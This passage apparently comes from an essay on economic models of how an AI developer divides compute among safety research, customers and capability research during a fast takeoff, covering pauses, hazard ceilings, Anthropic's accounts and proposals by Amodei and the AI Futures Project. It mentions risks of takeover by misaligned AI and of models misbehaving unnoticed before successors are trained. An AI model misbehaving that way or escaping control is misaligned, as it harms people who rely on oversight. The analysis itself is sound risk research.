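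Gan turns this into a rule for dividing compute between safety and customers at each date. Let A be the hazard still ahead, meaning the cumulative hazard from now to the end of the period. A small gain in knowledge lowers all of it by the same fraction, so the value of that gain is proportional to A. Let v be the value to customers of a fixed share of compute. On the best plan, safety compute must save the same amount of hazard per unit of lost service at every date. Otherwise the developer could shift some of it to a date where it saves more, and lower the risk at no cost. With square-root returns on both sides, this condition becomes

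safety share ÷ customer share = constant × (σ × A ÷ v)²

During the first year at full speed, A falls by only 11 percent while v nearly triples. The rising value of customer compute therefore provides most of the early reason to shift away from safety. Near the end, A falls towards zero, and the value of new knowledge disappears with it. Taking rates of change gives

monthly growth of the ratio = 2 × growth of σ − 2 × (hazard rate ÷ A) − growth of compute + 2 × discount rate − growth of model quality

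With constant σ, the only positive term is the discount rate, which is far smaller than the growth of compute. Those two terms alone make the ratio fall by at least 10.5 percent a month, and the others make it fall faster. The rule applies only while the developer can adjust both shares. In Gan's calculations, the safety share cannot fall below 5 percent, and once it reaches that floor it stays there.

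The simplest plan of this kind has two stages. The developer uses 25.8 percent of its compute for safety until it has covered three tenths of the capability range, at about month 12, and then returns to the usual 5 percent. The chance of catastrophe is 52.1 percent. When the developer cuts its safety share, 88 percent of the full-speed danger is still ahead, but its extra knowledge lowers all later hazard by 48 percent compared with the full-speed path. A constant 14.8 percent share doesn't give that much protection even on the last day.

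A plan with twelve stages starts with more than a third of compute in safety and lowers the share step by step, reaching 5 percent halfway through the capability range. It brings the risk to 51.0 percent, so a single well-chosen change of share achieves almost all of the gain. Letting the developer also take compute from capability research lowers the risk under the twelve-stage plan by at most another 0.91 percentage points at this budget.

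Gan found these plans by numerical search among rules with a fixed number of stages, and has no proof that they are the best possible. But using finer stages changes the risk by at most 0.06 points, so fixing the number of stages probably has little effect on the results.

### When it pays to wait

The argument for early spending weakens if safety research becomes more productive as models improve, as the AI Futures Project believes it does. Its post argues for slowing down late in the takeoff period, partly because smarter AI systems can help with alignment and governance, which makes the extra time more valuable. Gan's constant σ leaves out this effect, even though σ comes from that group's risk judgment.

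In Gan's equation, safety productivity must grow by more than 5.5 percent a month before the best ratio of safety to customer compute can rise. If productivity rises steadily with capability, it must more than triple over the takeoff period for the ratio to rise at any date. But even a tenfold rise, the same as Gan assumes for capability research, isn't enough while hazard follows its full-speed pattern. Most of the gain arrives in the last three months, when the danger is passing so quickly that new knowledge has little time to reduce it.

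Other assumptions change the strength of the effect. If safety learning depends on the amount of compute instead of the share, growth in compute benefits safety research as much as it benefits customers. That growth then drops out of the equation, which removes one of the main reasons for spending early. Danger that continues after the takeoff period also weakens the case for spending early, because knowledge gained late can still reduce risk. With constant σ and Gan's share-based learning, this continued danger slows the fall in the ratio but does not reverse it.

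The growth models of Jones and Aschenbrenner lead to the opposite pattern, with effort shifting towards safety as societies grow richer. Gan traces the difference to three assumptions:

- The service budget gives a unit of services the same weight at every date, however well served customers already are. The growth models let the value of an extra unit of consumption fall as consumption grows.
- The danger ends with the takeoff period, so knowledge gained near the end has almost nothing to protect. In the growth models, there is always a long future left to lose.
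- Safety learning depends on the share of compute, so growth in the number of chips makes a fixed customer share more valuable but not a fixed safety share.

The first assumption is the easiest to dispute. Gan shows that if the value of services follows a logarithm instead of a square root, growth no longer makes a fixed customer share more valuable, and the best timing also depends on how the customer share changes. A regulator has a reason to save part of the safety budget for later if they think customers with abundant AI services would hardly notice losing some of them. The three assumptions also reflect different problems. Aschenbrenner's simulation runs for centuries, over which people become much richer, while Gan divides a fixed budget across 18 months.

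There is also a practical objection to devoting more compute to safety early. The AI Futures Project suggests a legal minimum for safety compute that starts at about 5 percent and rises to perhaps 25 percent once auditors have seen that the compute produces safety results without much gain in capability. That schedule gives regulators time to learn, but by Gan's calculation it delays the extra compute until it is worth less. Regulators could learn without that delay by running the low-percentage trial before the takeoff period begins, and the group recommends piloting a minimum of 5 to 20 percent in advance.

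### Starting from a lower risk

Gan treats a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, which many people would reject at the outset, as the upper end of a range and repeats the calculation for lower values. In 2022, for example, the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and the median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent. Gan expects the risk during a full-speed takeoff to be higher, because these figures also cover futures without one.

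| Risk at full speed | After the 12-month pause | Constant 14.8% safety share | Same budget, best timing found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40% | 57.7% | 51.0% |
| 25% | 10.1% | 16.3% | 13.8% |
| 10% | 3.8% | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| 5% | 1.9% | 3.1% | 2.6% |

The best-timed plan removes 49 percent of the cumulative hazard in every row. At a starting risk of 5 percent, this nearly halves the probability of catastrophe. At a starting risk of 75 percent, it lowers the probability by a third, because the catastrophe can happen only once. The reduction in percentage points is still ten times as large at 75 percent as at 5 percent.

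The rows agree closely because Gan assumes that the pause removes the same proportion of hazard whatever the starting risk, which keeps σ at 0.0861 throughout. In practice, σ may vary with people's estimates of the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 5 percent may expect safety problems to be easy, in which case they should probably use a higher σ. Someone who thinks safety research has made little progress may believe both that the risk is high and that σ is low.

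The effect of a larger share depends less on the shape of the hazard. If state risk makes up a quarter or three quarters of the danger instead of half, the risk under the constant 14.8 percent share stays within 0.3 percentage points of 57.7 percent. If half of the danger falls in the second half of the capability range, the risk is 59.1 percent; if nine tenths does, it is 56.7 percent. These tests are fairly mild because the second half of the range takes up only the last three months, so a large part of the danger comes late in all of them.

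The judgments from the blog post matter more. The best-timed plan lowers the full-speed risk to 43 percent if the imagined pause leaves a 30 percent risk, but only to 58 percent if the pause leaves 50 percent. The length of the takeoff period matters even more. When Gan stretches it to 36 months and refits the model so that full speed still carries a 75 percent risk, the same 11.5 percent budget lowers the risk to 25 percent, compared with 51 percent in the 18-month scenario. Even a budget six times as large leaves a 30 percent risk in the 18-month scenario. The fitted σ hardly changes in the longer takeoff, but safety research has twice as long to accumulate results before the most dangerous models arrive.

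## Should the extra safety compute come from customers or from capability research?

In the plans described so far, customers give up nearly all of the compute that moves to safety research. The AI Futures Project would take that compute from capability research instead. One of its proposals would legally require at least 70 percent of compute to go to customers and at least 25 percent to safety research, which leaves 5 percent for capability research. Customers would then have a larger share than the 45 percent they get at full speed in Gan's model, and capability research would have a tenth of its usual share.

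Taking the compute from customers makes their service worse during the takeoff period but doesn't delay new models. If the compute comes from capability research instead, customers keep theirs but wait longer for better models. The delay also gives safety researchers more time to learn, but increases state risk.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan considers whether one more percentage point of compute for safety research should come from customers or from capability research, and compares the two options by how much hazard each removes per unit of service that customers lose. The comparison starts from a constant plan that gives 50 percent of compute to capability research, 35.2 percent to customers and 14.8 percent to safety research.

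### How much hazard each source removes

If customers pay, the extra point lowers cumulative hazard by 0.033, from 0.860. The chance of catastrophe falls by about 1.4 percentage points.

If capability research pays, safety research gets the same compute and the same 0.033, and the delay has its own effect on top. For a small cut in the research share, Gan splits that effect into two terms:

learning term = σ × y(s) × ∫ delay(F) × hazard(F) dF

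exposure term = ∫ slowdown(F) × state part of hazard(F) dF

Here hazard(F) is the hazard per unit of capability that remains after safety knowledge has reduced it. The delay is how many months late capability F arrives, and the slowdown is the proportional fall in the pace of progress at that level. The learning term measures the hazard that the added months of research remove, and the exposure term measures the hazard from spending longer at each level.

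For one percentage point of compute, the learning term is 0.010 and the exposure term is 0.002. The net gain of 0.008 brings the total reduction to 0.041, which is 25 percent more than when the compute comes from customers.

Learning clearly outweighs the slowdown because most of the added learning time comes before the most dangerous models. Taking a point from capability research postpones the end of the takeoff period by 0.11 months, or a little over three days, and this delay builds up gradually from zero. The slowdown shrinks over the same period, from 1 percent at the first capability level to about a third of a percent at the last, because the slower developer gets there with more chips.

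This advantage depends on safety research being productive. The learning and exposure terms are equal when σ is 16.3 percent of its fitted value. If σ were a tenth of its fitted value, the learning term would be 0.006 and the exposure term 0.009, so the delay itself would add danger. Taking compute from capability research would still lower total hazard, but by less than taking it from customers. If safety research produced no knowledge, moving compute to it from capability research would make catastrophe more likely, because the only effect would be longer exposure.

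### What each source costs customers

Customers who give up a percentage point of compute lose 0.39 units on Gan's service index, equal to about one week of average service during the takeoff period.

If the extra safety compute comes from capability research, customers lose 0.30 units because each better model reaches them later. They also lose because the takeoff period ends later, by an amount that depends on what the developer does after it ends. In Gan's model, capability stops rising at the end of the period, so capability research no longer needs its half of the chips. The value of finishing is the service customers gain if the period ends a month earlier.

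If customers can use all of the freed compute at once, their share jumps to 95 percent when the takeoff period ends, and they lose another 0.36 units from a three-day delay. If they can't use more than their usual 45 percent, they lose only 0.07 units from the same delay.

| Source of one more point of safety compute | Hazard removed | Services lost | Hazard removed per unit of service |
|---|---|---|---|
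| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can use all the freed compute | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if customers can use only their usual share | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

Taking the extra safety compute from customers therefore requires less sacrifice in the first situation. In the second, taking it from capability research requires less, because this removes more hazard and customers also lose slightly less.

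The break-even point lies between these two. Compute from capability research removes 25 percent more hazard, so it is worth using as long as customers lose no more than 25 percent extra, or 0.49 units. Later models account for 0.30 of that, which leaves about 0.19 for the later finish. Customers lose that much from a three-day delay if finishing raises the value of monthly services by 34 percent. Because value is proportional to the square root of compute, a 34 percent rise in value requires an 80 percent rise in compute, from 35.2 to 63.5 percent of the total.

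The extra safety compute should come from customers if the customer share after the takeoff period will be above 63.5 percent, and from capability research if it will be below. This break-even share stays below 66.3 percent however much danger continues after the takeoff period.

### What happens when the takeoff period ends

This rule makes today's choice depend on a guess about the customer share after the most disruptive period in the model. Demand might take time to catch up with the freed chips. If customers' use expands gradually over the two years after the takeoff period, an early finish matters more to them in Gan's calculation than if their use expanded at once. A delay postpones the whole expansion, and a given share of compute grows more valuable every month, so the advantage of taking the compute from customers rather than from capability research increases.

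The result is different if demand depends on the date rather than on what the models can do, perhaps because businesses need years to reorganise around AI. Finishing early then brings customers little extra service. Taking the safety compute from capability research becomes the smaller sacrifice if customers can't use all the compute until more than 53.5 months after the takeoff period begins.

Gan also tried a version in which the developer, once finished, returns customers to 45 percent of compute even though they could use more. The best two-stage plan then finishes in month 27.6 and lowers the risk to 38.6 percent, compared with 52.1 percent for the best two-stage plan that takes safety compute only from customers. Gan calls this gain spurious. The plan moves so much compute to safety early that customers lose nearly twice the budget by month 18, then makes up the excess by giving them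 93 percent of compute while it delays finishing. A finished developer could give customers just as much, so the delay looks useful only because this version arbitrarily holds them to 45 percent afterward.

A developer whose AI had just overtaken top experts would probably want to train a stronger one, and might keep half of its chips for that. The comparison doesn't cover this case, because in it capability growth and the need for capability research both end with the takeoff period.

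### What moves the answer

The starting risk doesn't affect this choice, though it strongly affects the percentages in the previous section. The break-even share is 63.5 percent whether the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent or 5 percent, because changing the overall level of hazard affects both sources equally. The length of the takeoff period and the growth of compute have little effect. Other assumptions can settle the question regardless of how much compute customers can use. The table gives the values at which they do, with the service budget at 11.5 percent except in its own row.

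| Assumption (baseline) | Capability research should pay, even if customers can use all freed compute | Customers should pay, even if they can use only their usual share |
|---|---|---|
| Research share of compute (50%) | Above 64% | Below 42% |
| Exponent ε, the response of capability research to compute (0.5) | Below 0.31 | Above 0.85 |
| Exponent on services in customer value (0.5) | At 0.25 | At 0.75 |
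| Fraction of safety learning that needs no dedicated compute (½) | At nine tenths | – |
| Safety productivity σ (0.0861) | – | Below 13.6% of baseline |
| Service budget (11.5%) | Above 30.2% | – |

Taking a percentage point of compute from capability research causes less delay when research has a larger share, because the point is a smaller fraction of that share. At a 65 percent share, losing one point delays the end of the takeoff period by 0.09 months, compared with 0.11 months at a smaller share. Customers also start with less compute when research has more, so each point they give up is a larger fraction of what they have. The delay is also shorter if the exponent ε is low, because extra chips then add little to the pace of capability research.

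The curvature of customer value has the strongest effect. When value diminishes quickly, customers hardly notice the first units of compute they lose, so the same service budget lets the developer take much more from them. With an exponent of 0.25, for example, an 11.5 percent budget cuts their share from 45 to about 28 percent. The comparison therefore starts from a point where customers have little compute left. Each further unit taken from them would remove a lot of value, so capability research becomes the better source.

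Gan cites short-run estimates that a 1 percent price rise reduces demand for language-model output by slightly more than 1 percent. If prices reflect what the last unit is worth to customers, this implies an exponent close to zero, which strongly favours taking compute from capability research. But this important input is poorly known, because customers may respond more to prices once they have had time to change how they work, which would imply a higher exponent.

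Larger service budgets have a similar effect because they also leave customers with little compute. At a budget of 30.2 percent, customers keep only 22 percent. Above that budget, capability research is the better source of the extra safety compute, even if customers could later use every chip. The next table gives the lowest chance of catastrophe that Gan found when the developer can change its shares over time.

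| Service budget | Only customers pay | Research may also pay; customers can use all freed compute | Research may also pay; customers can use only their usual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

At the smallest budget, the choice of source makes a difference of less than one percentage point, so a regulator with modest aims could reasonably ignore it and take the compute from customers early. The difference grows to 9 to 16 points at the largest budget, where the delays are still short, at most about three months in the third column and five in the last.

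The cuts to capability research, like the extra safety compute, come mostly early. At the middle budget, if customers can use all the freed compute, the best plan returns capability research to its usual 50 percent after about nine months. An early delay gives safety researchers more time before every later model and prolongs exposure only to weak models, whose state risk is low.

### Anthropic's accounts

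Gan compares the 64 percent line with a real research share, taken from Anthropic's 2026 filing for a stock-market listing. Serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of the company's compute spending in the first half of the year, which leaves at least 73 percent for everything else. That figure is above the line, so on it, extra safety compute should come from capability research. The same calculation for 2025 gives a minimum of 62 percent, which is just below the line.

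The 73 percent includes free users, who count as customers here. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates their share at no more than $640 million of the $8.95 billion bill. Training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models then make up at least 66 percent. Some of that is safety research, which Anthropic has put at about 6 percent of its research compute. Subtracting it leaves roughly 62 percent, again just below the line. Excluding the staff's everyday use of the models would lower the figure a little more.

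Even just below the line, capability research would be the better source of the extra safety compute unless customers could use almost all of the company's compute at the end of the takeoff period. By Gan's equations, the break-even customer share is nearly 90 percent when the research share is 62 percent.

Customers could perhaps use nearly all of the compute, since Anthropic reports that demand exceeds what it has available. But Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026), written after revenue growth slowed in the third quarter, raises the possibility that demand for the company's products is nearing saturation. Saturated demand would strengthen the case for taking the extra safety compute from capability research. Demand would weaken that case only if customers turn out to want nearly all of the compute.

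The other assumptions in the table are a bigger problem. The accounts don't show how strongly capability research responds to compute, and a high enough ε would reverse the answer. They also measure dollars instead of chips, for one company, before the takeoff period has begun. In estimates that Gan cites, research fell from about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 to about half in 2025, so a developer's research share can cross the threshold within a year. Anthropic's accounts favour taking the compute from capability research, but they are too weak to support a rule meant to last several years.

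### Models with only speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk that AGI ends in catastrophe but delays its arrival. The model has no customers, so the choice between customers and capability research doesn't arise.

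Their main result is that when more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger part of its own into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Beyond a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains why in an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) at the University of Chicago, where two of the three economists work. A firm that dropped out would still suffer if a rival caused a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and try to win.

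Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but the effect on safety depends on the same critical number of firms. If there are fewer firms than this, they use enough of the extra resources for safety that the risk falls, and if there are more, the risk rises. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk when there are few firms, according to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

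If a model lets a firm divide resources only between safety and speed, the firm can do more safety research only by slowing down. Gan's model adds a third use, serving customers, and a developer can nearly triple its safety share by taking compute from them, without delaying any of its AI models. A firm that is afraid of losing the race can therefore still do more safety research if it can accept losing some sales. The two-way split also makes slowing down look safer than it may be, because it assumes that whatever a firm takes from speed goes to safety. A real developer ordered to do less capability research could sell the freed compute to customers and add nothing to safety. This is a good reason for the AI Futures Project to propose separate minimums for customers and for safety.

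Gan's funding comparison leaves out the fact that customers also pay for the chips. It counts what customers lose but not the developer's lost revenue, and it assumes installed compute grows at the same rate however much the developer sells. That assumption is easier to accept over 18 months than over a decade, since Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware. Gan's paper on competing developers, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, goes further by assuming they get no benefit from serving customers. This isolates the incentive to race, but it removes one ordinary reason for a company to limit its research, which is that it could sell the compute instead.

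Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues add rivals. Gan's funding comparison has one regulated developer with no interests of its own and treats a three-day delay as a small loss to customers. A company in a race may care much more about those days and prefer to take the compute from customers, even when taking it from capability research would do society less harm. Gan sees a hint of this in Anthropic's accounts, since a company that keeps compute for research while customers are asking for more must value that research above the revenue it gives up. Part of that value comes from staying ahead of rivals. Gan argues that a regulator who also counts the risk of catastrophe would cut the research share before rationing customers any further.

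A rule that binds every developer would make such a cut easier to accept, because no developer would fall behind its rivals. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a single firm can also help by credibly committing to go slower, because its competitors then slow down too. But in Gan's racing model, rivals slow down only partially, and one developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule.

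## Can more compute replace more time?

Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, also calls for a common rule in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that the leading AI companies should slow down together and use the time for safety research. He saw little point in a pause when people first proposed one in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

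Current models can go wrong in ways that researchers can learn from. Amodei now thinks that developers could greatly reduce the risk if they had an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities and spent it on alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists other ways he would use the time: running the companies' operations more carefully, understanding what happens inside models, and testing them for longer.

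In Gan's equations, safety knowledge is the monthly rate of learning multiplied by the number of months, so more compute can replace some of the time. Under these equations, a 12-month pause with the usual share of compute for safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. A developer that never pauses also reaches 40 percent if it gives safety research about 32 percent of its compute throughout the takeoff period. If the developer takes all of the extra compute from customers, they lose a little over a third of their services in that period.

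Compute can replace a year in that sense, but not much more. If customers give up all their compute, a 29 percent risk remains, and lowering it further requires slowing capability research.

### What a month of pause is worth

Gan values a pause by what one more month of it does to the cumulative hazard:

value of a month = m × A − w

Here m is the safety knowledge gained in the month and A is again the hazard still ahead, so m × A is the hazard the month's research removes. The term subtracted from it, w, is the current model's state risk after existing safety knowledge has reduced it. At the start of the takeoff period, with the usual safety share, the value is 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.00235, or 0.117.

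The same comparison explains the 1 percent threshold in Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, which is roughly the yearly background risk of 0.1 percent divided by the 10 percent yearly fall in deployment risk. Binder adds that a government afraid for its own survival has a higher background risk and will stop waiting sooner. If it put that risk at 1 percent a year, it would deploy at a deployment risk of about 9 percent. Sharing a safety technique could then backfire by making a system just safe enough for such a government to deploy while it is still dangerous.

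In Gan's scenario, the value of a pause depends heavily on who gets the half of compute that capability research no longer uses. In the table, development follows the same full-speed path after the pause, but later. The last two columns apply Gan's equations to a pause at the start of the takeoff period.

| Use of compute during the pause | Learning speed | Hazard saved by a month at the start | Month when pausing stops paying | Risk after a 12-month pause | Risk after a 24-month pause |
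|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything serves customers | 0.5 | 0.057 | 14.8 | 57% | 41% |
| Safety keeps its usual 5% | 1 | 0.117 | 15.9 | 40% | 18% |
| Capability research's share goes to safety | 2.16 | 0.255 | 16.7 | 15% | 3% |

Bringing the risk down to 40 percent takes about 25 months if every chip serves customers, but only five and a half months if the chips used for capability research go to safety research instead. The AI Futures Project's simplest proposal is a pause in which all compute serves customers, the slowest of these options. The group offers it only as a stopgap, because it is the easiest version to enforce.

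Late in the takeoff period, pausing makes things worse in all three cases, because the current model is already dangerous to keep running and little hazard remains that new knowledge could reduce.

Even an early pause can lower the risk only so far, because the world is exposed to the first model while researchers learn. Over an endless pause, that exposure adds up to w ÷ m. The risk therefore can't fall below about 2.7 percent with the usual safety share of compute, or 1.3 percent if the compute for capability research goes to safety.

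Amodei's year or two could thus leave a risk of anywhere from 3 to 57 percent, depending on how the chips are allocated. All of these figures hold only if safety research is as productive as Gan's fitted value implies, and the people whose judgments Gan used are less hopeful about reaching the low end. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects stopping or pausing development outright but wants to slow it down, and suggests that the right choices can make the risks very small. One proposal is to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help improve future ones.

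Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project welcomes the waiting period but considers it too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland projects that the wait would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI systems helping on safety, and probably an agreement with China.

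The group's 40 percent judgment implies very productive research, yet the group also expects to need many years. These views can both be right if the first halvings of the hazard are much easier than the later ones. Gan's model doesn't allow for this, because its constant σ makes the fifth halving take no longer than the first. The 3 percent in the table's last column is therefore much less trustworthy than the 40 percent in the column before it.

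### Ceilings, deadlines and the minimum learning time

A regulator might want to promise a safe pace as well as a lower total risk. Gan studies two such promises. A risk ceiling limits the monthly hazard, and a development deadline limits how many months later than at full speed any level of capability may arrive. The deadline exists because a rival country could overtake a developer that falls too far behind.

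In Gan's scenario, the ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent per company, which is close to the AI Futures Project's example of 1 percent. The deadline is 12 months. At full speed, the hazard passes the ceiling in month 13.

The ceiling determines how much researchers have to learn. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state risk would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Bringing it under the ceiling requires

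S ≥ ln(2.82 ÷ 0.0492) = 4.05

which is 5.8 halvings. With every chip on safety research, the learning multiplier is 2.74, so knowledge grows by at most 0.0861 × 2.74, or 0.236 a month. Dividing one by the other gives the minimum learning time:

minimum time = ln(final state risk ÷ ceiling) ÷ (σ × largest multiplier) = 17.2 months

A halving takes 2.9 months at this speed. At the usual share, it takes about 8 months, and the whole task would take 47. Compute can therefore save at most about 30 months. The other 17 are unavoidable in this scenario, regardless of the order of the work or how the developer divides its chips.

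The 17.2-month minimum is shorter than the 18 months that full-speed development takes, but it assumes that no compute goes to capability research, so the developer would have no final model at the end of it. If capability research keeps its half of the compute and safety research gets the other half, S reaches only 3.2 by month 18, and the final hazard, including step risk, is about 0.22 a month. That is more than four times the ceiling, so giving safety research a larger share of compute cannot bring the final hazard within the ceiling without some delay.

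The deadline allows 12 months of delay, for a total of 30 months. If safety research were less productive than the fitted value implies, the minimum learning time would be proportionally longer. At 0.57 times the fitted value, it would take all 30 months, and below that no rule could meet both requirements.

A regulator therefore needs to know the lowest productivity that the evidence cannot rule out, which Gan calls the productivity bound. A regulator who thinks the productivity of safety research may be only half the fitted value should not promise both this ceiling and this deadline.

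One option is to keep the ceiling and drop the deadline. Gan simulates a rule that slows development just enough to stay under the ceiling and gives the freed compute to safety research. The rule delays development by 12 months at the fitted productivity, 25 months at half that productivity and 52 months at a quarter of it.

A ceiling on the monthly hazard can even raise the total risk. If productivity is a quarter of the fitted value and the danger is adjusted so that full speed still carries a 75 percent risk, the ceiling raises the risk to 95 percent, because the monthly hazard stays low but lasts for many more months. A ceiling is a weak guarantee in any case, because a hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months would add up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. A limit on cumulative hazard would more directly limit the total chance of catastrophe, which is what most people care about.

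### Learning first, then catching up with the schedule

The minimum learning time assumes that all compute goes to safety for the whole period. A real plan must leave some compute for capability research, and Gan proposes one, called "learn-then-replay", that needs surprisingly little. The developer first puts all its compute into safety research for a year, while its best model stays at the initial capability. It then follows the full-speed development path one year late.

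Growing compute is what makes it work. Installed compute quadruples during the year of waiting. On the full-speed path, capability research begins with half of the original compute, which is now one eighth of the total:

50% × 1 = 12.5% × 4

The two paths then stay matched, because compute grows at the same rate in both. The developer reaches every capability level exactly 12 months late while using 12.5 percent of its chips for capability research. The other 87.5 percent can go to safety research, which runs at 2.59 times its usual speed, nearly the maximum.

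This plan meets both promises if safety productivity is at least 0.69 times the fitted value. At that minimum, the year of waiting adds 1.96 to safety knowledge and the 18 months of development add 2.78, which together are just enough to hold the last model at the ceiling. The chance of catastrophe is 8 percent at the minimum productivity and 2 percent at the fitted value.

For values between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results don't show whether any plan works. Most of this gap comes from step risk, because the minimum learning time includes only the final model's state risk, while a developer moving at full pace also incurs an equal amount of step risk. Offsetting that step risk takes one more halving.

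To get this safety, customers go without service for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years, most of which comes after the takeoff period. A regulator that is more confident about safety research could choose a less strict policy.

| Plan | Lowest productivity that keeps both promises | Risk at fitted productivity | Services lost over two years | Services lost over five years |
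|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn for 12 months, then give safety all spare compute | 0.69 | 2% | 100% | 13% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then give safety 40.1% | 1.00 | 8% | 52% | 4.1% |
| Learn for 12 months, then return safety to 5% | 1.08 | 9% | 51% | 4.7% |

The middle plan is the cheapest of its kind if the regulator can rule out productivity below the fitted value. The last plan exceeds the ceiling at the fitted value, although its total risk is only slightly higher. Better evidence about safety research would therefore be worth a good deal to customers, because the regulator could then choose a cheaper plan.

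The strictest plan might not go so smoothly. In the model, compute again grows regardless of how much the developer sells, but a company that served no customers for 30 months would probably need public money or very patient investors to buy four times as many chips.

The plan also assumes that knowledge gained from the first model will help protect the last one. If half of that knowledge loses its value over the takeoff period, the required productivity rises from 0.69 to 1.07 times the fitted value, and the plan no longer achieves its stated aims in Gan's own scenario.

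A slower takeoff makes the promises easier to keep but leaves customers worse off. If full-speed development takes 36 months, the necessary productivity falls to 0.50 and the plan's requirement falls to 0.59. But customers then wait 48 months for any service and lose 43 percent of their five-year value.

### Compute that builds up during a pause

The plan works only if the developer limits capability research to an eighth of its compute after the pause. If the developer returns to using half, as it usually does, capability research will have four times the compute it had when the pause began and will progress twice as fast as it did at the same capability level before the pause.

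A 12-month pause at the start then delays the end of the takeoff period by only 5.2 months. After the pause, the developer covers in about 11 months what would have taken 18, so safety researchers lose most of the time they gained. If the developer gives capability research's compute to safety during the pause and then returns to its usual split, the lowest risk Gan finds is 20 percent. If the developer instead keeps to the original pace after the pause, the risk is 15 percent.

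Faster progress after a pause isn't always harmful in this model. It also shortens the time spent with dangerous models, which lowers state risk. Gan isolates this effect by supposing that safety research produces no knowledge at all:

change in cumulative hazard = state risk while waiting − state risk avoided by moving faster afterwards

With the risk at full speed again set at 75 percent, a 12-month pause at the start gives a first term of 0.028 and a second term of 0.201. The pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by nearly five percentage points even though nobody learns anything. If the pause starts later, the developer holds a more dangerous model during it, and a pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk.

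This reassuring result assumes that step risk doesn't depend on speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow that it might. If so, the danger of rushing after a pause could outweigh the benefit of the time saved, because developers might have less chance to notice that a model was misbehaving before they trained its successor.

Gan cites the AI Futures Project, which warns that chips left unused under an international agreement could cause a very fast takeoff when the agreement ends, and Bostrom, who lists the build-up of compute among the ways a pause can backfire. A rule for pausing therefore needs a rule for resuming that limits capability research more tightly as the total number of chips grows.

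### Waiting until stronger models can help

All of these plans pause early, while models are weak. Bostrom instead argues for being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until artificial general intelligence exists, then pausing briefly before deploying it widely.

Safety researchers can study earlier systems and develop theories, but they can't test the system that matters most until it exists. Once it does, they can examine it directly, restrict what it does and use its abilities in their own work. Bostrom expects a few weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, followed by about a year of slower but still fast progress. He then expects the easier problems to run out and progress to return to roughly its earlier rate for several years before nearly stopping.

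When gains are concentrated like this, the best pause often lasts months or a few years. Speeding up development beforehand can even be worthwhile, because the productive period then starts sooner. If tests can show how dangerous the system is, Bostrom prefers a policy based on their results to a fixed date, so that repeated failures lengthen the pause.

Gan derives an exact condition for when a later pause is better than an earlier one of the same length, if development afterwards follows the same path. Let the pauses start at t1 and t2, and let the takeoff period end at T without a pause. The later start is better if

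∫ (t2 to T) hazard × (e^(−z1) − e^(−z2)) dt > ∫ (t1 to t2) hazard × (1 − e^(−z1)) dt + E2 − E1

Here z1 and z2 are the knowledge from the earlier and later pauses that is still useful at each stage of development, and E1 and E2 are the state risk incurred during each pause. The left side is the extra protection from having learned more by waiting. The right side is the protection the developer gives up between t1 and t2, plus any added danger from holding a stronger model during the pause.

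Waiting can be worthwhile because better models may make research more productive and because knowledge gained later has less time to go out of date. The table shows how much each effect matters for a 12-month pause in which the compute used for capability research goes to safety research.

| Safety productivity at the end of the takeoff period | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best start |
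|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Tripling productivity doesn't by itself change the best date for the pause, because a pause at the start already removes 89 percent of later hazard. A later pause would produce more learning, but the further reduction in hazard would be too small to make up for the months without protection. If early knowledge also fades, a pause at the start leaves more hazard to remove, and a later pause is better.

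By month 9.2, the developer has covered about 18 percent of the capability range. Research is then 22 percent more productive than at the start, and its results keep 14 percent more of their value to the end. Only about 6 percent of the full-speed danger has passed. Even so, starting the pause on the best date lowers the risk by just three points more than pausing at once. In a 36-month takeoff under the same two assumptions, the best time to start is month 26, and the gain is six points.

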